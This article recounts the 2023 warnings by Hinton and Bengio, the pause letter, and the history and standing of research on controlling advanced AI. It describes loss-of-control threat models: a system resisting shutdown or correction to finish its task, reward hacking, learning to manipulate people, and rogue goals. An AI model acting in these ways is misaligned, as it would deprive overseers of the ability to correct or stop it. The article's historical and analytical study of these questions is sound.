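# The 2023 public warnings by senior machine-learning researchers and the standing of research on controlling advanced AI

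## What control research is and how it stood before 2023

In the spring of 2023, several of the most senior researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, said publicly that people might lose control of advanced AI. The best known were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Two documents became the public record of these warnings, and many senior figures signed one or both. The pause letter, published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. The extinction statement, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

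By 2023, a small number of researchers had worked for about a decade on the danger of losing control of advanced AI, while most others in their field had avoided the subject.

### Control research and its neighbours

Control research is technical work that aims to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend and open to correction. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) illustrate the problem with an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. A designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own dirt container. The highest-scoring plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again repeatedly. The software has not malfunctioned, but the instruction rewards picking up dirt, when the designer wanted a clean floor.

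Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Russell and colleagues describe how it could arise. Suppose a system selects whatever actions best complete its task. It will do worse if someone switches it off or changes its goal, so plans that prevent either will tend to score well, whatever the task. The same holds for plans that gather information or resources. This hardly matters in a weak system such as a vacuum cleaner, which anyone can unplug. In a very capable system with a badly specified goal, such plans would keep people from correcting the goal, which is the error they most need to fix. Researchers call a system without this tendency corrigible, and in 2015 they did not know how to build one.

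Control research includes alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and monitoring also count when their purpose is to keep a system correctable.

Ordinary reliability engineering addresses a different question, which is whether a system meets its stated requirements. An engineer who verifies a system proves that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The system can still fail because φ is false in the real world, a problem engineers have long experience with. It can also satisfy ψ when ψ is the wrong requirement, as with the vacuum cleaner. No proof settles whether ψ is right, since nobody has a separate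 formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. Conventional software safety methods also assume that people wrote the program's control structure explicitly, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, whereas the developers of a learning system choose an objective and some data and then find out how the resulting system behaves. The two fields still overlap. A speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings and is confidently wrong on noisy ones has a reliability problem, and researchers worried about much stronger systems study the same failure.

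AI ethics mostly concerns whom a system harms and who is responsible for the harm. For example, an employer's screening program may discriminate against applicants while doing exactly what the employer intended. That is a serious wrong, but better control over the program would not fix it.

Most surveys and paper counts use the label "AI safety research", which is broader and looser than "control research". For instance, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted work on explainability, fairness and privacy as technical AI safety, alongside work on whether a system can be interrupted. They found far more work of the first kind than of the second. A rise in "AI safety" papers may therefore include very little control research.

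### How machine learning grants standing

A subject has legitimacy when a research community accepts it as proper scientific work. In machine learning, a subject gains legitimacy gradually through decisions researchers make about one another, not from an official body. They make these decisions mainly at the large annual conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), which matter more in this field than journals do. The conferences also host workshops, and new topics often appear there first because the organisers review papers more lightly and accept more of them.

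| Channel | How it confers standing | What legitimacy would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Conference acceptance | Anonymous reviewers, mostly authors themselves, choose the papers for the main programme | Control papers in the main programme, and reviewers who judge the method without objecting to the topic |
| Faculty and laboratory posts | Committees and managers hire on publications and references | Openings that name the subject, and doctoral students who can choose it without hurting their prospects |
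| Grants | Panels of established researchers rank proposals | Money from general science funders as well as from donors who already fear the risk |
| Approval of senior people | Supervisors, referees and invited speakers indicate which problems deserve a career | Eminent researchers who take up the subject or advise students to do so |

These channels reinforce one another, because hiring committees count conference papers and the people they hire later review submissions. This makes it hard for an outside topic to gain acceptance. It also means that progress in one channel is weak evidence of progress in the others, since a wealthy donor can fund a dozen posts without changing any reviewer's mind.

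### The 2015 letter and the 2016 paper

The first large-scale attempt to get senior researchers to endorse control research came eight years before the 2023 warnings. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a four-paragraph open letter with a longer research agenda by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark attached. Over 70 researchers had signed by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the total later passed 8,000. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, the founders of DeepMind, at least four past or serving presidents of the main American AI association, and Oren Etzioni, who thought the press was exaggerating the dangers.

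They could all sign because the letter's requests were so modest. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and spoke of avoiding "potential pitfalls". It did not mention extinction, and the word "control" appeared only in the name of the field of control theory, so even someone who thought loss of control was a fantasy could sign.

The attached agenda went further. Its first half covered unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, along with the four technical questions of verification, validity, security and control. Its second half applied the same four questions to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and discussed corrigible systems, "containers" for untrusted systems, and the difficulty of verifying a program that rewrites itself. The agenda did not claim that such systems were near. It argued that a non-negligible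 probability was enough to justify a modest research budget, just as homeowners buy insurance without believing that their house will probably burn down. It acknowledged that an expert panel convened by the AI association in 2008–09 had been sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", though that panel had also recommended more research. It closed by rejecting the charge that its concerns were "anti-AI".

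Elon Musk soon gave the institute $10 million for a research programme, as Galef (2015) reported in *January 2015 Newsletter*. One of the institute's grants supported Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, while he worked on the paper that did most to make the subject recognisable to machine-learning researchers.

That paper was Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from a group at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design, and sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. An office-cleaning robot illustrates all five of their problems:

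- The objective is wrong. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route (a side effect), or it switches off its own camera because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- The objective is right but too expensive to check often. The robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, and nobody has time to inspect every decision. This is scalable oversight.
- The objective is right but learning goes badly. The robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or brings factory-strength chemicals into an office (a shift in conditions).

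For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments that a graduate student could run. On oversight, it suggested letting a learning system see its reward in only a small fraction of episodes while still judging it on all of them. The system would have to learn which easily observed signals, such as visible dirt, predict the harder-to-obtain human judgment, and when they stop doing so. Researchers could already test this on Atari games.

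Amodei and colleagues deliberately set their work apart from the "futurist community" and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit whose approach they called more philosophical. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and cited critics who had found talk of superintelligence imprecise. Chris Olah's announcement for Google, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". Yet Amodei and colleagues' paper still included the old worry, noting that where a person supplies the reward, a system could have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get more of it. They described loss of control without using the words, which suggests they doubted their colleagues would accept a more explicit discussion.

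*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* became a standard reference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) called its scheme "commonly cited", tested three of the five problems against real deployments, and looked for what the scheme left out.

### Ridicule, indifference and "too early"

David Krueger's serial memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, is the fullest first-hand account of how colleagues reacted. Krueger began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, with Bengio among his supervisors, and is now a professor there. He recalls open mockery in the early years. When he told labmates over drinks what he expected from superhuman AI, they looked at him as though he were mad. He writes that Bengio blamed public concern on people reading too much science fiction, and once argued that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. Bengio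 signed the 2015 letter but also sent the group an article critical of it. Krueger replied, and 66 messages followed.

By 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to indifference. When Krueger told a stranger at a conference that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, the stranger would say "That's cool" and describe a project in computer vision. *Diary of a Doomer* credits the change partly to *Concrete Problems* and to the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine-learning conference. Other researchers gave up nothing by tolerating the work, since people in the field already pursued all kinds of speculative ideas.

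A third attitude was that the problem might be real but work on it was premature. In Krueger's retelling, Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, compared such work to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Within a few years, Bengio moved to a milder version of this view. He thought the concern was valid and that it was good for a few people to think about it, but that other things were more pressing. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, who watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016, was struck by how often researchers stood up to insist that the talks keep to short-term issues (Conn 2016, *Transcript*).

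Krueger initiated the 2023 extinction statement, so a story of long hostility followed by vindication suits him. Some of his own evidence weakens that story. He reprints an email he sent his research group during the argument over the 2015 letter, in which he described the study of these risks as "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He has been blunter about the risk to careers, telling a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction risk was a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. One man's memory cannot establish how common these attitudes were, and the surveys of researchers that began in 2016 are better evidence. But the caution of the 2015 and 2016 documents fits his account, and both come from people who were trying to persuade the same audience.

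The sceptics had respectable reasons. Krueger himself collected them in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), and one commenter who knew the arguments for concern still found six of them compelling. Sceptics argued that people who predict doom from new technology have usually been wrong, and that nobody had given a concrete account of how the catastrophe would happen. They considered the claim extreme, impossible to test by experiment, and unlike anything in the behaviour of existing systems. They also thought that the danger, if real, was too distant for useful work. Busy people need such rules of thumb to decide what to look into, and Krueger conceded that colleagues who never examined the subject may on some level have been right.

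The research community had made scepticism about its work easier. Much of that work appeared in blog posts and the comments beneath them, as Juric and colleagues observed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided to keep most of its results private, so reviewers could not credit them. The community's social manner also put people off. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that academics' suspicion resembled what one feels towards a religious recruiter. Critics also objected that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from the discrimination and other harms that AI was already causing. Krueger traces the lasting quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics to this period.

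Three of the six reasons on the list (no experiment, no resemblance to existing systems, too far off) depended on the state of the technology, so they would weaken as the systems improved, whether or not anyone prominent spoke up.

### What existed by the end of 2022

The field became more interested in alignment from about 2020. Large language models such as GPT-3 had abilities that users could not easily get out of them, and companies needed the models to follow instructions. One remedy was reward modelling, in which developers train a model to predict human judgements and then use its predictions as the reward. *Concrete Problems* had listed the idea in 2016 as an approach to scalable oversight, and by 2022 it had commercial value. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger attributes the new interest in alignment to this usefulness and explicitly not to fear of extinction. Researchers usually came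 to see alignment as a real technical problem but not as a threat to humanity's survival.

Institutions for this research also existed. DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams, and former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, had founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. Russell had set up a centre at Berkeley in 2016. Krueger had become an assistant professor at Cambridge, where his group grew to seven doctoral students, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. The main programme of NeurIPS had included control papers since at least 2016, when it accepted a Berkeley method for machines that infer a person's goals while working alongside them. In 2017 it accepted a method by Christiano and colleagues for learning from human comparisons. The further reading section of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020)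 lists several related technical agendas. The field was several years old but still small, with a few hundred people by the usual estimates for 2022.

Senior researchers were slower to approve of the work. Krueger recalls that at every conference in the early 2020s, he met students who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors had told them it was a waste of time. From 2021, and more so in 2022, he also noticed established researchers coming to him privately with worries about extinction, often hinting first to see how he would react. He credits the extinction statement with catalysing the respect that came afterwards, but by his own account the change began a year or two earlier and was driven at first by products. This leaves open whether the 2023 warnings changed how the field treated this work or came when its treatment was already changing.

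## Why Hinton and Bengio changed their public position

Hinton and Bengio had both signed the cautious 2015 letter, but neither had treated loss of control as a pressing problem. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the summer of 2023, both began saying publicly that it was. They changed their minds mainly about how soon machines might match people, and much less about whether people could control such machines.

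### Hinton: copies that pool what they learn

For most of his career Hinton expected to die before his project succeeded. According to Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he thought neural networks might come to fruition a century later. At the Royal Society in London in 2015 he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Even so, he thought governments would use it to terrorise people, and when the magazine's reporter asked whether anyone could control an AI, he answered that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He said he carried on because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

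Hinton was still not alarmed in 2018, when he spoke to Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers. He thought it might take between 10 and 100 years for a machine to hold a wide-ranging two-hour conversation as well as a person. He said that nuclear war and an engineered virus were much bigger threats to humanity than AI, and that people should worry about those.

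In March 2023, CBS News asked Hinton how likely it was that AI could wipe out humanity, and he replied that it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had left Google, his employer since 2013. Within days he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his view on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. At a talk in Cambridge, he said the switch had happened a few months earlier, according to the New Statesman.

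Using ChatGPT had unsettled Hinton. He had once answered an interview request from Fox News by writing "Fox News is an oxy moron", and he asked the chatbot to explain the joke. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it replied that the line likened the channel to OxyContin, an addictive drug. Rothman reports that Hinton was astonished.

Hinton's public argument starts from the fact that digital neural networks can be copied exactly. A trained network is a long list of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between its units. Any suitable computer that loads the same weights will behave in the same way. Developers can therefore run many identical copies and give each one a different part of the training text. Each copy calculates how its own part would change the weights, the machines combine these changes, and every copy applies the result. Every copy thus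 learns from all the text, though it processed only its own part. Hinton told the BBC, in remarks that Fortune (2023) quoted, that it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them learned.

People cannot share what they know this way, because no two brains have the same wiring. One person's connection strengths would be useless to another even if a surgeon could copy them, so someone who understands quantum mechanics has to explain it slowly, in words.

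These technical claims hold up well, since developers already train large models on many machines in this way. Hinton also used the word "instantly", which needs a qualification. Copies share what they learn while developers are training the model. ChatGPT did not update its weights during a conversation and share what it learned with every other user's chatbot.

Hinton had long believed that the way neural networks are trained could not surpass the brain's way of learning, which had benefited from millions of years of evolution. In 2023 he pointed out that language models have far fewer connections than a brain yet know perhaps a thousand times as much as one person, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He took this to suggest that digital intelligence might be the better kind. This step in his argument is weaker than the previous one,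 because a system can know more than any person and still plan or reason worse. Hinton himself had expected in 2018 that good reasoning would arrive late.

Hinton argued that more intelligent systems could become dangerous because gaining control helps with almost any goal, a point he took from Russell and colleagues. He expected that someone would sooner or later let these systems choose their own subgoals. He added that a system would not need a body to do harm, because it could learn manipulation from everything people have written about it and then get people to act on its behalf.

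The last premise is a judgement about timing. Hinton said the machines were "very close" to human intelligence, based on his impression of what the newest models could do rather than on any calculation. This premise did the most to change his position. He had made the point about connection strengths in 2018 and the point about weaker minds controlling stronger ones in 2015, but neither had alarmed him while machines that intelligent seemed decades away.

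Hinton offered no remedy in 2023. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect companies and countries to do so. He did not accuse Google of doing anything wrong. In August 2025, by then a Nobel laureate, he proposed programming AI systems with something like maternal care for people (Shein, 2025, *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*). The idea goes back to his conversation at the Royal Society, where he had named a baby controlling its mother as the one case of a weaker mind controlling a stronger one.

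### Bengio: from a distant worry to 5 to 20 years

Bengio changed his mind more slowly than Hinton and left a fuller record, mainly in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument about losing control of superhuman machines, but did not change his work. He believed that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", that society would benefit greatly in the meantime, and that nobody could design safety mechanisms for machines so unlike the existing ones. He did take other harms seriously, helping to start the discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI and supporting rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons.

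When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. He told WNYC Studios that he had expected systems of that quality to take 10 or 20 years, and human-level ones perhaps 50. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, was visibly better at deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which psychologists call "system 2" thinking. Bengio guessed that its developers had mostly added computing power and data, without changing anything fundamental.

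He had also been working for more than two years on a new method of training large networks that might give them the reasoning they still lacked. If his method or someone else's worked, his old estimate was far too long. He replaced it with a range of 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

Only part of this reasoning is technical. Anyone could check that the new models handled language well and reasoned better than the old ones. Bengio's 5-to-20-year range rests on a guess about OpenAI's methods and a hope for research he had not finished. He was well placed to make both judgements, but nobody else could check them.

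In March he signed the pause letter. On 22 May he published an essay that sets out the danger as a chain of hypotheses and claims. Bengio (2023), in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His argument has five steps:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence.
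2. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people. It could copy itself, combine the experience of all its copies and read the whole internet.
3. Developers already use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to build systems that pursue goals. If steps 1 and 2 are right, someone could therefore build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own.
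4. Such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals reliably protect human well-being. This follows almost directly from the definition.
5. Nobody knows how to guarantee such goals. Someone could therefore build a rogue system as soon as researchers learn how to build a superintelligent one.

The first three steps are technical claims. Bengio thinks most scientists accept the first, and the second is a more general form of Hinton's argument about copies. But he also lists advantages that brains have over current AI. Evolution gave brains useful built-in assumptions, and a brain runs on about 12 watts, compared with roughly a million for a cluster of the kind that trains a large model. None of the five steps includes a date, so a reader could accept them all and still expect superintelligence to be more than a century away.

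They also show only that someone *could* build a rogue system. Bengio describes several ways this might actually happen. A person who wants to kill on a vast scale could give the system that goal, and it worried him that users had so easily bypassed ChatGPT's restrictions with prompts. Developers could also build a rogue system by accident. A system told to fix climate change might design a deadly virus, because people are the main obstacle to fixing it. Fierce competition would also give armies and companies reasons to allow their systems more autonomy than is safe.

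Bengio compares the accidental route to the way corporations behave. Society wants companies to provide useful goods without doing harm, but it cannot write that down precisely, so it tells them to maximise profit within the law. Some find loopholes, and some lobby to change the law. The more powerful the company, the more loopholes it can find. He expects a small error in a machine's goals to grow with the machine's power in the same way.

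He raises the obvious objection himself: harm is possible but not certain, and researchers may solve alignment in time. He replies that they have not solved it yet, and that caution makes sense until they do. That is a judgement about how much risk to accept, which more technical knowledge would not settle. The five steps also don't address whether one rogue system could defeat people who have powerful AI of their own, which a sceptic would ask early.

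In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, dated 24 June, Bengio (2023) says many experts agree that superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years, and concedes that they could also take decades. He wrote the document partly for himself, because he would have liked someone to convince him that there was no need to worry.

In his August essay, Bengio asks why it had taken him so long. The BBC had run a headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies saying this. He had told the BBC that the change was emotionally hard for someone who had built a career and an identity on doing something useful. Bengio writes that most people want to think well of themselves, so researchers who meet evidence that their work may be destructive tend to dismiss it or look for comforting arguments. He says he did this himself after reading Russell, "somehow looking the other way". He also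 writes about his grandson, then 20 months old, and about wishing on some days that he could push the thoughts away.

This is a convincing explanation of Bengio's own delay. It is much less useful for deciding who is right, because how comforting or frightening a belief is doesn't show whether it is true. Bengio largely accepts this. He expects that biases still affect his thinking, and he criticises both people who are certain of doom and those who dismiss the danger as science fiction.

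Bengio has since shifted his focus from warning about AI to building safer systems. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that designs AI meant to be safe from the start. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the United Nations scientific panel on AI, to which he was appointed in February 2026. The Singju Post's introduction to one of his interview transcripts describes a move from deep anxiety to a more optimistic approach. His estimate of when catastrophic harms could occur has changed less. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a talk in which he placed them "three to 10 or 20 years" away, and quotes a listener's complaint that he had passed over the damage chatbots and fake videos were already doing.

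### Russell, LeCun and Ng

Stuart Russell already held this view and had argued for it in public since at least the 2015 research agenda. His concern never depended on advanced AI arriving soon. He argued that people should learn how to keep control of machines more capable than themselves before building them, and that the research could take a long time. *Human Compatible* also proposed a technical approach, in which designers make machines uncertain about what people want so that a machine has a reason to ask questions and to let someone switch it off.

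Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, but he had made his name in probabilistic reasoning and decision-making, while Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had built deep learning. Bengio read Russell's argument carefully in 2019 and found no fault with it, but it did not change what he worked on. He saw no evidence that it applied to his own lifetime until ChatGPT came out.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and once briefly a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, saw the same products and drew the opposite conclusion. A Financial Times podcast in autumn 2023 presented him and Bengio as the two sides of the dispute. He gave two technical reasons for his view.

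One disagreement concerns how the systems work, and therefore how soon to expect dangerous ones. LeCun argued, as he had in a 2022 position paper, that a language model learns to predict text and lacks much of what an intelligent agent needs, including a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He did not expect larger language models to have these either. He thought human-level AI would need a different design, and that nobody could sensibly judge the safety of a design that did not yet exist.

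Hinton rejected the premise. He told Rothman that a system has to understand what a text says to predict the next word really well. Bengio's reply is harder to dismiss, because he agreed with LeCun that something was missing and had written papers about it. But as far as he could tell, GPT-4 had improved at reasoning without any new principle, and he thought his own research might supply what was still missing. So he and LeCun disagreed mainly about how long it would take to develop the missing parts. Language models have since become much better at reasoning and at carrying out long tasks, which counts against the strongest form of LeCun's claim. But their developers also added new training methods, so the progress does not show that size alone was enough.

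LeCun's other reason did not depend on how soon the machines arrived. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people have this desire because evolution favoured it in a social species. LeCun reasoned that engineers choose a machine's goals, so they can omit the desire and build in limits. He expected them to improve those limits gradually, as they had with aircraft.

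The reply is that a machine may seek control simply to finish its task, without wanting power for its own sake. Bengio agrees with LeCun that nobody should build a survival instinct into an AI, and would prefer systems that do not pursue goals at all. But he doubts that engineers can write limits without loopholes, or that everyone would use safe designs if they existed. LeCun's position depends on engineers finding and fixing their mistakes while the mistakes are still small. Neither side could properly test that assumption in 2023, because no existing system was capable enough.

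Andrew Ng also remained unconvinced. In 2023 he wrote that he saw AI as part of the solution to pandemics, asteroids and other threats to large parts of humanity. His objection was mostly about priorities and resembled Hinton's own ranking of threats in 2018.

### Why a founder's change of mind carries weight

Researchers decide what to read partly by who wrote it, and many people who had predicted disaster from AI had never trained a large model. Hinton and Bengio had helped invent the methods behind such models, so colleagues could no longer assume that the worry came from not understanding the technology.

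Building neural networks is a different skill from forecasting, though, and the experts had forecast badly. ChatGPT came a decade or more earlier than Bengio had expected. According to The New Yorker, Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said in late 2014 that describing the content of an image would take at least 20 more years of basic research, and a month later Google announced a network that wrote captions. Both men expected progress to take longer than it did, which is a reason to give more weight to early dates, but not to trust the new estimates just because eminent people made them.

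LeCun is equally eminent and reached the opposite conclusion, so Hinton and Bengio's eminence doesn't settle the matter either. Attention was also uneven, because a founder of the field usually makes headlines only when he renounces his earlier view.

Hinton's own career shows how little authority should count. He told Ford that referees in computer vision used to reject LeCun's papers even when LeCun's systems beat the best rivals, because they had already decided what a correct answer looked like. In 2012 two of Hinton's students won a public image-recognition contest with almost half the error rate of the best competing systems. Within two years these results had persuaded the whole field to switch to their approach, which the reputations of its advocates had failed to do. In 2023 there was no similar way to test warnings about losing control of AI because, as Bengio acknowledged, nobody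 could run an experiment on machines smarter than people. With so little direct evidence, colleagues had more reason than usual to consider what respected people believed.

A speaker also seems more credible when he gives something up to speak. Hinton left a senior post at Google, and Fortune reported that he had resigned so that he could share his concerns. His sacrifice was smaller than it looked, because he was 75, gave his age as part of the reason for leaving, and had sold his company to Google for $44 million a decade earlier. Bengio kept his job but gave up the comfortable belief that his life's work was good for the world. He told TIME that it was like learning he had been building a bomb. These sacrifices suggest that both men meant what they said and were not staging a publicity stunt, but they do not make the forecasts any more accurate, just as LeCun's salary from Meta does not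 refute his arguments.

The two changes of mind would be stronger evidence if Hinton and Bengio had reached them independently. If a colleague thinks one such change should double her odds that the danger is serious, two independent changes would multiply those odds by four. If Bengio had merely followed Hinton, the multiplier would stay at two.

Bengio's change of position was only partly independent of Hinton's. He signed the pause letter in March, before Hinton left Google, so he was not following Hinton's public lead. But in his August essay he credits Hinton's Cambridge talk for the argument that human-level machines would automatically become superhuman, and Russell's book for making him more aware of the danger. He also thanks Krueger, his former student, who had been arguing with him about it for years. Both men were also reacting to the same two products, ChatGPT and GPT-4. If these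 gave Hinton a false impression of how close human-level AI was, they probably misled Bengio in the same way.

A Canadian research institute paid for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun to meet and exchange unpublished ideas when most of the field was hostile to neural networks. LeCun disagreed with the other two about the danger of AI, so belonging to this small group did not determine what a member would think about it.

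Hinton's and Bengio's support was useful to younger researchers whether or not the two men were right. Bengio spoke about taboos among AI researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023). A student whose supervisor dismissed alignment could now name two founders of the field who took the subject seriously. Hinton also encouraged such students directly. U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* reports his advice to compare the number of people making AI more capable with the number trying to keep it under control, and then ask where they could make the most difference.

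## The March 2023 letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute consulted Bengio while drafting the pause letter, and he signed it. Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not sign. The institute dated the letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and it became public on 28 March. Unlike the institute's 2015 letter, which had asked for research that almost nobody opposed, this one asked a few companies to pause work already under way.

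### What the text asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) first claims that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. A footnote lists twelve supporting works, ranging from a 2021 paper on the harms of existing language models to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. To support its next claim, that current systems are already becoming human-competitive at general tasks, it cites OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a study from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. It also describes the laboratories as racing to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, can understand, predict or reliably control.

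The letter then asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The institute had kept loss of control out of its 2015 letter. The 2023 letter named it openly but did not use the word "extinction", and it listed loss of control alongside propaganda and unemployment, so someone worried about only one of these could have a reason to sign.

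The letter's central request was a halt that would begin immediately and last at least six months. The halt was to be public, include every key developer and allow outsiders to verify it. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute replied, "That point is now."

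The letter called for laboratories and independent experts to use the halt to write shared safety rules, and for outside auditors to check that developers followed them. The rules were meant to ensure that any system that met them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody in 2023 knew how to show this for a large language model, so a reader who took the standard literally could conclude that the halt should last for years.

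Control research was a small part of what the signatories endorsed. The institute wanted research to concentrate on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Interpretability and alignment belong to control research, but a laboratory could make a model more accurate without learning anything about how to keep it correctable. The letter also called for public funding for technical safety research, alongside policies that included a new regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to identify machine-made content, and liability for harm.

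Within days, the Future of Life Institute clarified its request in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). It said the pause would not stop AI research in general or affect products already on the market. The pause would apply only to the few developers able to train something larger than GPT-4, so nearly all university groups could have continued their work. The institute did not expect regulation to be in place after six months. It hoped that the companies would use the time to agree on a safer way to proceed, and that the political will to regulate would outlast the pause.

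### Real and false signatures

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the early signatories, reports that weeks before publication the institute's staff wrote personally to researchers and people in the industry, and hundreds of them signed. Apart from the few people the institute had consulted, these signatories first heard of the letter when someone asked them to sign it. Later, anyone could add their name through a form on the letter's page.

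Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters began adding names through the form. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared at the top of the list, so Altman seemed to be calling for a halt to his own company's work. Anthony Aguirre of the institute told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reports that impostors signed as China's president, Xi Jinping, and as LeCun, who opposed the letter.

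The Future of Life Institute responded by collecting signatures without displaying them until its staff could catch up, and said it had individually verified the names near the top. This came too late for some people in the field, who told Gorrell they didn't trust any of the list. On another of its open letters, the institute says it checks all published names by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review them. It marks a name as verified only after contacting the person directly or finding a public declaration.

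The backlog largely explains why published totals differ so much. Kahn (2023), reporting for Fortune on 29 March, gave more than 1,100 signatories. On 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000. The lower figures match the names on display, and the higher one must include people whose signatures had not yet been checked. The Brussels Times' *More than 12,000 signatories call for slowing down the development of AI* gives a total of about 50,000 signatures, of which the institute had authenticated about a quarter. Struckman and Kupiec's figure of over 50,000 is probably also a count of submissions. The letter's own page showed 31,810 in August 2026, which is the safest figure to use.

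These totals do not measure opinion among machine-learning researchers. The institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, but did not give their fields. A few names matter more than the total for the standing of control research. Besides Bengio and Russell, they included Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, and John Hopfield, who would share a Nobel Prize with Hinton in 2024 for work on neural networks. Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also signed, but Vice found nobody from OpenAI.

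### Why the early signatories signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote their study for a course at MIT in the spring of 2023, and it was not peer-reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through a questionnaire.

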